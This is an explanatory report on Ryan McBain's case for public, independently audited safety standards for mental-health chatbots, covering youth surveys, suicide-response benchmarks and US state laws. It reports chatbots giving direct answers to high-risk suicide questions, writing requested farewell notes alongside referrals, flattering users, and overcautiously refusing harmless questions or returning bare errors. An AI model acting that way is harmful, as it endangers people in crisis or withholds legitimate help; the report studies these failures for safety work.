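# Ryan McBain's position on regulating and standardizing mental-health chatbot safety

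## What McBain asks of AI companies and regulators

Ryan McBain is a senior policy researcher at RAND, a US nonprofit research institution, and an assistant professor of medicine at Harvard Medical School. He studies how AI chatbots respond to people in psychological distress. Since 2025 he has argued that chatbot companies should have to meet public standards for safety, which mental-health experts would help write and outsiders would check. He is a health economist rather than a clinician; NCDI Poverty Network's staff profile, *Ryan McBain*, lists a master's degree and a doctorate from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He gives the fullest account of his views in RAND's podcast interview *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?* (2026), where he says that seeing patients all day never appealed to him and that a good policy can reach millions of people.

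McBain mostly discusses general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions on any subject and which their makers do not sell as mental-health care. He also discusses companion chatbots, which maintain a social relationship with the user, often through a fixed character. He grants that companion chatbots may lead to harm more easily, but he would focus mainly on the big general platforms because so many more people use them.

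### The gray zone

In an August 2025 New York Times essay, *Teens Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. That's Alarming*, McBain wrote that chatbots often operate in a "gray zone between advice and therapy." The blog post *Chatbots as therapists, and recommendations on how to proceed* (2025) quotes the essay at length. He gave an example the following month in a Harvard Gazette interview, *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* The average teenager tells a chatbot that she had a fight with her boyfriend today and can't believe they are still stuck on the same thing, rather than asking it for cognitive behavioral therapy, a common form of talk therapy. The reply may well draw on techniques a therapist would use, but no one has to show that it works because it hasn't been called treatment.

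A lot then depends on how one defines mental health. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published figures on conversations that involve a mental-health emergency, and these come to a tiny fraction of the total. McBain's complaint is that such a count leaves out the millions of people who use chatbots to cope with ordinary emotional trouble, much as they might use a friend or a therapist. (He concedes that too broad a definition would cause problems of its own.)

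Most mental-health conversations with chatbots do not alarm McBain. He told the Harvard Gazette that if a user mentions struggling with anxiety, a standard chatbot will acknowledge the feeling, suggest getting out of bed and exercising, and offer ways to manage negative thoughts, which he considers sensible. He worries about users with psychosis, users who withdraw from other people, and users with suicidal ideation, which ranges from passing wishes to end one's life to active planning. In the New York Times essay, he wrote that chatbots refuse to answer blunt questions about suicide methods but can falter when someone expresses distress ambiguously or has passive suicidal thoughts.

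### How many young people ask chatbots for help

The urgency of McBain's requests comes from two national surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21, both with funding from the US National Institute of Mental Health. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey from early 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports on a November 2025 survey with similar questions and a new one about whether users had told anyone. Both research teams avoided clinical terms so that 12-year-olds could understand the questions. They asked about seeking advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous, so "mental-health advice" in these results covers a bad day as well as a depressive episode.

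| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,058 of 2,125 contacted | 1,009 of 1,727 invited |
| Feelings the question named | sad, angry, nervous | sad, angry, nervous, stressed |
| Had ever asked a chatbot for such advice | 13.1% (about 5.4 million people) | 19.2% (about 8.2 million people) |
| Same, ages 18 to 21 only | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Users who asked at least monthly | 65.5% | 42.8% |
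| Users who found the advice somewhat or very helpful | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Users who had told no one | no figure | 63.3% |

Some of the rise from 13% to 19% may be an artifact of changes to the questionnaire. The November version added "stressed", a broad term, to the list of feelings and named more products, including Character.AI and Meta AI. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the press release for the later survey, describes growth of more than 40% over a year, but the dates in the earlier paper put the surveys eight or nine months apart.

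Regular use did not grow. Multiplying the rows of the table shows that about 8.6% of all young people asked at least monthly in early 2025, and about 8.2% in November, so the increase came from people who ask less often than that. It was also mostly among under-18s. The age weights in the two papers imply that use roughly doubled among 12- to 17-year-olds, from about 8% to about 16%, and barely changed among 18- to 21-year-olds. These are rough estimates from small samples (the early survey had only 147 respondents aged 18 to 21), but they support McBain's focus on teenagers better than they support the idea that a whole generation constantly consults chatbots.

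The helpfulness ratings are weak evidence of clinical benefit. Two-thirds of users in the November survey chose "somewhat helpful" and a quarter chose "very helpful," but McBain and colleagues caution that these ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people. Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School, who worked on both surveys, said in Harvard Gazette's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (2026) that it is still an open empirical question whether the advice is helpful and accurate. McBain has found chatbots useful for his own problems and says he would probably side with the 90% of users who rated them helpful.

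The secrecy matters more to his case. Only 16.4% of users had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. The exact shares are uncertain because fewer than 200 users entered the team's regression analysis, but it is clear enough that most had not told one. If adults seldom know that a conversation took place, they cannot correct a bad answer, so any protection for the teenager has to come from the product.

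### Safety and quality

McBain treats whether a chatbot is safe and whether it helps users as separate questions. He says in the RAND podcast that safety is in some ways the easier of the two because it tends to be binary. A chatbot should never encourage or help someone to attempt suicide, and it should always refer a user who shows suicidal ideation to human help, such as a clinician or a crisis line. In the United States, people can call or text the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline at 988.

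An outsider can check either rule by reading transcripts, and a chatbot can satisfy one while breaking the other. McBain's team saw chatbots respond to some of the most dangerous questions with only an error message. This gives the user no harmful information, but it also leaves a person in serious trouble without help, which McBain considers a separate problem.

The rules are binary about what a chatbot must do, but much less so about when it must do it. Someone has to decide which messages show suicidal ideation, and McBain thinks chatbots handle the ambiguous ones badly. Danger can also build up over a conversation. He told the Harvard Gazette that a user who mentions suicidal thoughts and then asks a series of questions about means should set off a different kind of trigger from a user who asks any one of those questions alone. Some questions about suicide are harmless, such as which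 state has the highest rate. To sort questions, his team uses a clinician-rated risk level, a score from very low to very high assigned by mental-health experts. The score reflects how far a direct response, one that gives the information requested, could help someone harm themselves. Where to draw the line on that scale is a matter of judgment, so the rules are near-binary at most.

There is no comparable rule for quality. McBain says no one knows how the benefits compare when one person with generalized anxiety disorder sees a human therapist and another takes advice from Gemini or ChatGPT. A handful of studies look at whether heavier chatbot users are more sociable or more withdrawn, but the findings are correlational, and he does not consider the studies very sophisticated. To measure the difference, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who got some other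 kind of help, or none.

### What companies and governments would have to do

McBain's first demand is that companies disclose the benchmarks they use for mental health, so that experts can examine them, and present the results in a form that children, parents and lawmakers can interpret. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or scenarios with a scoring rule, used to compare models. He says that OpenAI's general health benchmark currently gives a score between zero and one, and readers cannot tell what grade that amounts to. Jonathan Cantor, a RAND colleague who worked on both surveys, said in Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) that few standardized benchmarks exist for mental-health advice and that companies disclose little about their training data.

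McBain wants a consensus scientific body, rather than the companies, to set the benchmarks. Federal and state governments would make outside audits routine, with a body the company does not control regularly checking its models against a set standard. Governments would also set "reasonable targets," and a company that missed them would face closer scrutiny or penalties until it improved. His reason is that the platforms essentially regulate themselves at the federal level. He thinks lawsuits and news coverage put some indirect pressure on them, but outsiders who ask exactly what a company tests for learn little.

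In the podcast, McBain does not specify an agency to house the scientific body, a pass mark or a fine. His account of who should set the acceptable level of risk has also changed. In September 2025 he wanted experts to determine it, in a statement that the American Medical Association (AMA) might endorse or legislators might enact. By March 2026 he wanted scientists to choose the tests and governments to set the targets. This matters because a lenient target can make a strict test ineffective. In June 2026 the AMA cited his team's survey in an article that describes well-designed AI tools as a complement to clinicians, not a replacement for them.

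In addition to benchmarks that test a model in advance, McBain wants a person to step in when a real conversation turns into a crisis. He takes the idea from the dating app Bumble, where someone who receives a lewd or offensive message can press a button to report it, and an employee can then judge the case. A chatbot conversation has no second person to report it, so the company would need a classifier, a program that scans conversations and flags those that show signs of a given risk. An employee would review each flagged conversation within a set time and, where necessary, contact the user or a parent. McBain says this is his personal opinion and admits that it is complicated.

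For minors, he asks for age checks and tighter limits. He says algorithms can estimate a user's age fairly well, and platforms could then restrict some kinds of information for teenagers, cap their time or add further guardrails. The brain regions that govern impulse control, emotional regulation and risk assessment are still maturing in teenagers, which he thinks makes them easier to influence and worse at judging whether advice is safe. Using the clinicians' risk scale, he tentatively suggested that children and adolescents get direct responses only to questions of medium risk or below, that adults also get them for high-risk questions, and that nobody get them for very-high-risk ones. He added that an agreed process for making such decisions matters more than his particular cut-offs.

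### Clinical trials and the example of Therabot

McBain would hold companies that advertise a chatbot as good for mental health to a higher standard. He points out that OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a cure for depression, while other firms do promise help with mental health or well-being. He wants those firms to meet something closer to what regulators expect of a medical device, with clinical trials showing that the product beats a realistic alternative, such as having no access to care. The trials would use standardized outcomes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or a similar body could review.

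In 2025, McBain came across an example of what he fears. A company was marketing to schools a platform whose chatbot offers students cognitive behavioral therapy. Its evidence came from 40 or 50 students out of a pool of 3,000, with no control group. Emotional distress had eased very modestly after one month and not at all after three. But a few results were statistically significant and a journal published the study, so the company can now tell schools that peer-reviewed research supports the platform.

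His counterexample is Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built specifically for mental-health support. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), it was the first mental-health chatbot based on generative AI to have published clinical trial results. In the Dartmouth team's randomized controlled trial, adults who used Therabot reported significant reductions in depression, anxiety and concerns about weight, as well as a strong sense of connection to the chatbot.

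McBain calls the trial remarkable but limits what anyone may conclude from it. Its participants were adults, and the points about adolescent development give a reason to doubt that teenagers would respond the same way. The result also doesn't carry over to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because Therabot's makers designed it for therapy, whereas a general-purpose model learns from vast amounts of internet text and has to serve every purpose. In his New York Times essay, McBain therefore calls for large trials, particularly with teenagers, that test chatbots both on their own and alongside human therapists.

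The FDA has not authorized any chatbot as a medical device for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Government Accountability Office. Two companies advertise an FDA designation that speeds up review but does not guarantee approval.

### From measurement to enforcement

McBain's demands grew out of his research testing language models. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, March 2025) examined whether three widely used models could tell appropriate from inappropriate replies to a person with suicidal ideation. It used an existing questionnaire, the revised Suicidal Ideation Response Inventory, as a benchmark. In the August essay, McBain built on this approach by recommending trials for teenagers, clear benchmarks for crisis situations, and a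 regulatory framework akin to the one for medical devices. In September he added an independent third party to hold companies to the benchmarks, and in the March 2026 podcast he added audits, targets and penalties.

McBain used the second survey to make a new argument about timing. In July 2026 he wrote a commentary for the health-news site STAT, RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), whose full title also calls for rules to keep teenagers safe. He wrote that the jump from one in eight to one in five "should end any illusion that this is a speculative problem."

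In October 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues, with McBain as last author, published *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They compared the chatbots' own websites with their application programming interfaces, which other developers use to build a company's model into their products. Direct responses to questions about suicide were more common through the interfaces. To illustrate the danger, the team describes a child who confides suicidal thoughts to an AI-driven character in a video game whose developer never planned for a crisis. They conclude that evaluations and policies should take account of how people reach a model, so an audit of only ChatGPT's own website would no longer be enough.

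### A middle path

McBain calls himself "kind of a pessimistic optimist." He wants chatbots to have a place in mental health care, partly because many people otherwise get no care. About 40% of American adolescents with a major depressive episode receive no treatment. The New York Times essay describes a "middle path" that could take two forms. A chatbot could connect a teenager it flags as at risk to a live therapist, or a chatbot with proven therapeutic value could deliver the care itself while human clinicians check in regularly. He considers outright bans on AI in therapy severe. He advises people to feel free to talk to AI about their problems, to treat it as a complement to human professionals and not a substitute, and to dial 988 in serious need.

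McBain predicts that if governments and companies do none of this, the public will come to feel about chatbots as it now feels about social media, with parents and schools turning to bans. He thinks the evidence on social media and mental health is more nuanced than the anger suggests, and that only proper trials can disentangle it. There is still time to collect evidence on chatbots before the public turns against them.

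McBain thinks evidence can settle how much mental health care chatbots might eventually take on. He can already imagine a general-purpose chatbot referring users with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder to a therapy chatbot like Therabot, as long as they are not in an emergency. He rules that out today for people in immediate danger. But he told the Harvard Gazette that referring people with suicidal ideation to a chatbot could make sense in five or ten years, if trials had shown that it helps them better than humans do.

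## Clinician-rated tests as a safety standard

The audits McBain wants would need a way to turn clinical judgment into a number. His team published two attempts at this in 2025. Chatbots rated other people's replies to suicidal patients in one study and answered questions about suicide in the other. Both studies used 2024 models that newer versions have replaced, so the scores don't describe current products. The methods are still usable, and another research team has rerun one of the tests on later models.

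### Marking other people's replies

The first study used the SIRI-2, a questionnaire on replies to suicidal ideation that mental-health workers use in training. In each of its 24 scenarios, a patient says something that reveals depression or suicidal thoughts, and two clinicians respond. The test-taker rates each of the 48 responses from –3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). A panel of suicide experts had earlier rated the same responses, and the score adds up the distances between the test-taker's ratings and theirs, so a lower score is better. The best possible score is 12.9 rather than zero, presumably because the experts' averages fall between the whole numbers that test-takers can choose.

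Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, ChatGPT-4o 45.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.5. Lower scores are better. McBain and colleagues compared these with human scores from earlier studies. American counselors with master's degrees scored 54.7 before a course in suicide intervention and 41.0 after it, and experienced volunteers on a Belgian crisis line scored 47.5. So Claude did better than the counselors did after the course, and Gemini did about as well as they did before it.

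All three models rated the replies higher than the experts did, by an average of 0.86 points for ChatGPT, 0.73 for Gemini and 0.61 for Claude. Over 48 replies, ChatGPT's difference adds up to about 41 points, which is nearly all of its score, although it ranked the replies in much the same order as the experts did (the correlation was 0.93). Gemini's ratings also varied noticeably when different members of the team ran the same test.

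In RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), McBain called the models "surprisingly discerning." But the paper acknowledges that "serving as referee is not the same as active engagement." A chatbot that can recognize a good reply won't necessarily write one, and a regulator would want to know what replies users receive.

### Thirty questions, 9,000 replies

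The second study, in Psychiatric Services, came closer to that. McBain's team wrote 30 questions about suicide, covering statistics, policy, requests for help, the process of an attempt and the lethality of different means. Thirteen clinicians, including psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, rated the risk of each question on a five-point scale, and the average rating set its risk level. The team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, and two researchers coded all 9,000 replies as direct or not. When a reply was not direct, they also noted whether it suggested seeking help or gave a hotline number.

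A chatbot that shares the clinicians' judgment should give direct responses less often as the risk rises. Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, reports that this pattern held at the lowest and highest risk levels, except that Gemini answered only a quarter of the very-low-risk questions directly. None of the three chatbots directly answered any very-high-risk question, which McBain told the Harvard Gazette was "quite reassuring."

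The chatbots were inconsistent on questions between the lowest and highest risk levels. ChatGPT gave direct responses to high-risk questions 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) note that the odds of a direct response to low-, medium- and high-risk questions did not differ statistically from the odds for very-low-risk ones. The chatbots could distinguish the riskiest questions from the rest, but they distinguished little among the lower levels of risk.

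The test is smaller than its 9,000 responses make it sound, because it repeats the same 30 questions. Asking each one 100 times shows how consistently a model treats it. Only five of the questions are high-risk, so a change in a model's behavior on one of them can move its high-risk average by 20 points. The clinicians were also a small convenience sample, and McBain says in the RAND podcast that some of them work at RAND.

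When ChatGPT referred users to a hotline, it consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988. It also often declined low-risk requests for help, such as one for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. McBain said Gemini would hardly answer anything that contained the word "suicide." He also objects to bare error messages, but these were not the usual form of refusal, and in March 2026 he said he was not sure they still happened as often.

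A simple count of direct responses makes all of these failures look like caution. The team did record referrals separately, and any standard based on this test would need a separate pass mark for them.

### The same questions on newer models

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put the 30 questions to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and to Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The table shows how often each model gave a direct response, with the 2024 results for comparison. (The published averages imply that there are only four very-low-risk questions.)

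| Model | Very low risk (4 questions) | High risk (5 questions) | Very high risk (6 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| Claude, 2024 | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini, 2024 | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 33.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 56.2% | 0.2% |
| Ash | 5.3% | 0% | near 0% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 gave less than half as many direct responses to high-risk questions as the 2024 ChatGPT, but the number rose again with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 gave a direct response to one very-high-risk question in 81% of attempts, which accounts for almost all of its 13.7% direct-response rate for very-high-risk questions. Stamatis and colleagues accessed the models through OpenAI's programming interface. Cantor's team later found direct responses more common there than on chatbots' own websites, so ordinary ChatGPT users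 may have seen fewer of them.

McBain's tentative cut-offs would let chatbots directly answer adults' questions at any level below very high risk. By that rule, GPT-5 passes, GPT-5.2 very nearly passes, and GPT-5.1 fails because of one question. For teenagers, the limit is medium risk, and all three models fail. Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the user's age and on where the cut-offs are set.

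Ash looks like the safest product in the table, but by the standard McBain applied to Gemini, it refuses too much. It gave direct responses to about 5% of very-low-risk questions, 27% of low-risk ones and 18% of medium-risk ones, so it answered medium-risk questions more readily than very-low-risk ones. Stamatis and colleagues write that Ash adjusted its directness to the level of risk more appropriately than the general-purpose models, but their figures suggest otherwise. GPT-5 gave direct responses to 100% of the lowest-risk questions, 62% of medium-risk ones, 34% of high-risk ones and none of the highest-risk ones, which is close to the pattern McBain's team was looking for.

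Ash's indirect replies may be defensible, because someone who asks a therapy app about suicide statistics may be working up to a disclosure, and a good counselor might ask why they want to know. Under the coding, that question and a flat refusal both count as indirect, so someone would have to read Ash's replies to find out which it was giving. The same behavior would be much harder to justify in a general-purpose chatbot, which also has to serve students and journalists. A chatbot that never answered anything would get a perfect score under a standard that only limited risky answers, so a standard also needs a minimum rate of direct answers to harmless questions.

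### Real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues argue that small sets of invented questions are a poor guide to what happens in use. They took 20,000 random Ash conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, and had a language model flag any that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 800, of which Ash's separate classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed 80 cases. Ash had offered crisis resources during 77 of those conversations, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

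This is a good result for Ash, but clinicians read only flagged conversations, so the true number of misses could be higher. Flagging in the December batch also required three of four runs, up from one in September, so clinicians probably didn't see some ambiguous conversations. The audit looked for missed crises, so it doesn't show whether Ash refuses too much.

The classifier's record is weaker than the overall one, because it missed about 15% of the known cases even if all 456 of its detections were genuine. Detection would be harder for the classifier in McBain's proposal for human review, because most general-purpose chatbots handle far more varied conversations than Ash does.

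The audit also found language that no list of questions would contain. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. The classifier missed it when the user wrote only in code, but Ash's conversational model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

### Testing whole conversations

McBain's test covers only a single exchange, so it can't show whether a chatbot notices risk that builds gradually. VERA-MH, a benchmark that the mental-health company Spring Health helped develop, is meant to test for this. A language model plays a user, following a clinician-written profile, and talks with the chatbot for up to 20 turns. Another model rates the conversation on whether the chatbot detected risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of AI.

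In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 such conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The chatbot failed to notice a risk in only 1.5% of ratings, but in 53% it failed to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. McBain's team didn't code for that kind of failure, though a clinician would probably consider it a basic one.

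Even with the same detailed scoring guide, clinicians in the study gave different ratings about a quarter of the time, and the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm." The AI judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. The leniency that McBain found in 2024 mostly disappeared once a judge had a detailed guide, and the main judge was too harsh about as often as it was too lenient. But the judges missed 15% to 23% of the behavior that clinicians considered highly harmful, depending on the judge, which is a high miss rate for a test that might decide whether a company pays a penalty.

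Bentley and colleagues say that nobody should use VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification. All six of their clinicians worked for Spring Health. Spring Health has since used the benchmark to score its own AI at 82 out of 100, above the general-purpose chatbots. As with Ash, a company was involved in a test that ranked its own commercial product above others. The scores may be accurate, but McBain's independent scientific body would avoid this sort of conflict of interest.

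Another company, mpathic, tested models on 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, which 50 licensed clinicians designed. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models handled explicit suicide risk better than murkier cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful responses. (mpathic works directly with leading AI labs, according to its press release on WBOC.)

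The same model, GPT-5.2, gave direct responses to 56% of McBain's high-risk questions. The two results are compatible because a role play tests how a chatbot treats someone in evident distress, while the 30 questions include no information about the person asking. Whether a direct response does harm depends a good deal on who is asking and why, and the clinicians had to rate McBain's questions without knowing either.

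### Help and harm in the same reply

The largest recent test comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants, the newest from July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still struggled with ambiguous requests, such as creative writing about suicide.

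Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models increasingly urged users to seek support and then, in the same reply, supplied the farewell note or story they had asked for. This is progress of a kind, since older systems were more likely to supply it with no safety message. But it complicates McBain's rule about referrals, because a chatbot could pass a referral test while doing what the referral is supposed to prevent. An auditor would therefore have to score the whole reply.

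In October, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that deals with referrals in more detail. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of its 718 conversations. Each conversation has a list of specific things a good reply should do, weighted by importance, and three AI judges vote on whether a reply did each of them. The median score among 25 models was 71.4% of the available weight, and the best was 88.4%.

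The models were good at avoiding harm and worse at taking action. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmlessness but only 46% of those for de-escalation. Models scored about the same whether the user was thinking about self-harm, planning it or acting on it. They also scored about the same with minors as with adults, although the benchmark's criteria don't cover the particular resources a minor would need.

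In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one of the actions that clinicians had listed. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these cases and found that the model named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% and offered no route to human help in only 5.5%. So about 8% of recognized crises got no crisis line or emergency service, and about 2% got no route to human help. The 35% figure drew attention, but Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, misreported it as the share of test conversations in which models recognized a suicidal user and still did not direct them to a hotline. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, a TIME report of 9 October, is probably about the same study.

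Those numbers are still too high for products with so many users. But McBain wants results that parents and lawmakers can interpret, and this episode shows how easily a single percentage can mislead them. A published standard would be more useful if it separately reported how often a chatbot offered no human help and how often its help was incomplete.

DistressBench also suggests that bare error messages still occur. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. It did so in 34% of those with a pattern of escalation but in under 1% of those about planning a suicide, so the filter seems to have been reacting to the wrong signal.

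None of these benchmarks measures what happens after a referral. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of the nonprofit Crisis Text Line is unsure who follows through on referrals and whether the handoff works. McBain's team wrote in the SIRI-2 paper that cutting a conversation short with a hotline number could be a missed opportunity. His later rule that a chatbot should always refer a suicidal user is compatible with this concern, as long as the chatbot also continues the conversation.

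### Keeping a standard current

As a regulatory standard, the 30-question test would work best for detecting failures. It is cheap and repeatable, and it caught a serious lapse in GPT-5.1 that a user might otherwise have found first. Failing a very-high-risk question is good evidence of a problem, but passing is much weaker evidence of safety because the test leaves out long conversations, indirect language and the quality of the help. To assess those, a regulator would need something closer to VERA-MH or DistressBench, although their scoring is more open to dispute.

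Any fixed list of questions also becomes less useful over time. Stamatis and colleagues reran an older set of plainly unsafe requests, on which GPT-4 had once scored 89%, and every model they tried got nearly everything right, so the set can no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. Companies can also train on questions they have seen. Scale AI keeps half of its conversations private for this reason, and an official auditor would probably have to do the same. That conflicts somewhat with McBain's demand for benchmarks that the public can examine. One workable compromise is to publish the scoring rules and sample questions but keep the actual test questions hidden and change them periodically.

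McBain thinks companies would gain from public benchmarks too. In 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*, he said that transparent benchmarks would give OpenAI and others something to point to. His study appeared on the day the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over their son's suicide (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has since released its own mental-health benchmark, which it says it developed with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

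McBain wants to keep up with the pace of change by testing faster. In March 2026 he said his team was building a platform that could run new models through its benchmarks on the day they come out. The team does not appear to have published any results from it by early December. If the platform works, it could catch a lapse like GPT-5.1's on the first day, provided the team tests the consumer apps as well as the programming interfaces.

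## State laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

A good test changes little unless a law requires companies to use it. Congress has not passed such a law, and McBain said in the March 2026 RAND podcast that the states are "kind of all over the map." He finds Illinois's ban on AI therapy severe. He calls California's approach the most comprehensive but doubts how much it will achieve. California has since passed another law that comes much closer to what he wants.

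### The Illinois ban

The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0054*) took effect in August 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence," unless a licensed professional conducts it. Those professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts.

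AI may still handle scheduling, billing, and therapy notes. A therapist who uses it on a recorded or transcribed session must first tell the client in writing and get consent. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

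Supporters argue from the fact that therapy is a licensed activity. States don't let untrained people treat patients while waiting to learn whether they are competent, and supporters see no reason to be more lenient with software. Barbara Hernandez, a state representative who backed the bill, asked people to imagine a patient with severe stomach pain being diagnosed by someone with no medical training, "or even worse, some chatbot imitating a real doctor" (Illinois House Democrats, 2025). The act's purpose clause describes AI systems as one kind of "unlicensed or unqualified" provider.

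A license also comes with responsibilities such as mandated reporting, the legal duty to report suspected abuse. *Paranoid Android*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, summarizes comments to an FDA advisory committee in which clinicians argued that AI cannot meet these responsibilities or exercise judgment about an individual patient. GAO cites experts who think it is too early to consider substituting any chatbot for professional care.

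McBain partly accepts this, saying that an outright ban "might be a good idea for now." But he thinks lawyers could argue at length about what "therapeutic decisionmaking" means. The act does leave "therapeutic decisions" undefined, although it defines ten other terms, but that phrase appears only in the rules for licensed professionals. The vagueness that matters most is in the term companies have to worry about, "therapy or psychotherapy services." The act defines these as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, and "improve" could cover a meditation app.

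The law's text more strongly supports McBain's worry that the ban could remain after the reasons for it are gone. The law has no expiry date, and Aldhalimi (2026) points out in *Governing AI for Mental Health* that it has no exception for FDA-approved products. Even if a therapy chatbot passed every trial McBain could ask for, Illinois would still prohibit it until legislators changed the law.

The act also seems to rule out his middle path, in which a chatbot delivers care and clinicians check in regularly, because licensed professionals may not let AI communicate therapeutically with their clients. Read literally, the rule against detecting mental states could even stop a clinic from using a classifier to flag suicidal patients, which seems at odds with the law's aim of protecting them.

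McBain's last objection is that the law won't affect a teenager at home who tells ChatGPT about a fight at school. He is probably right about ChatGPT, but the teenager's being at home has little to do with it. The ban covers any therapy offered to the Illinois public over the internet. ChatGPT probably escapes because OpenAI doesn't sell it as therapy and can claim the exception for self-help resources. (Whether a chatbot that answers back counts as "self-help materials" is another thing lawyers could argue about.)

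The law did affect Ash, the mental-health chatbot that flagged crises fairly well in its maker's own audit. Fortune (2025) reported that Ash blocked Illinois users and urged them to email their legislators. In the message to users, Ash's maker complained that the law had shut out Ash and similar apps but left the chatbots it was aimed at "free to cause harm." The complaint is fair, despite the company's commercial interest, because people in Illinois lost a chatbot with a dedicated suicide classifier and kept the general-purpose ones. Ash's blocking of Illinois users also suggests that McBain goes too far when he says the law is mostly unenforceable. Companies that market a product for mental health have much more reason to comply than those that avoid the word "therapy."

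Clinicians have to work out for themselves whether a given AI tool is legal, and Aldhalimi doubts that licensing boards have the technical knowledge to judge. Aldhalimi cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 56% of psychologists had used AI in their practice at least once in the past year. The act leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so by Aldhalimi's reading, a psychologist could face a penalty for using a tool that a psychiatrist can use with the same patient.

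### Nevada and Utah

Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, resembles the Illinois law but fixes some of its gaps. It covers psychiatrists and prohibits AI providers from offering tools that would deliver mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000 per violation. It also bars AI from doing the work of a school counselor, psychologist or social worker. A state agency with mental-health expertise handles violations by AI providers.

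Utah permits mental-health chatbots and regulates how companies sell them. Since May 2025, a company must disclose that the user is talking to AI, may not sell identifiable health data, and faces limits on advertising. Fines go up to $2,500 per violation. Companies that adopt certain safety protocols, and describe how licensed clinicians took part in development, gain a legal defense if the state accuses them of a violation. Aldhalimi objects that this makes the safety measures voluntary, and that the law doesn't define meaningful clinical involvement, so a company could qualify with very little of it. A benchmark would fit well into this law, because Utah could reserve the defense for products that pass one.

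### California's 2025 laws

California passed two laws in October 2025, and both came into force at the start of 2026. The narrower one, AB 489, deals with impersonation. California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025) bars developers and deployers of AI from using words that imply a health care license, whether in advertising or in the chatbot's replies. Each use is a separate violation, and the state's licensing boards can seek court orders to stop it. The reasoning is close to that of the Illinois sponsors. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025) notes that existing protections for medical titles explicitly covered only individuals and corporations. But AB 489 does not regulate the quality of advice. A chatbot can give a suicidal teenager bad advice and still comply, as long as it never implies that the advice comes from a licensed human.

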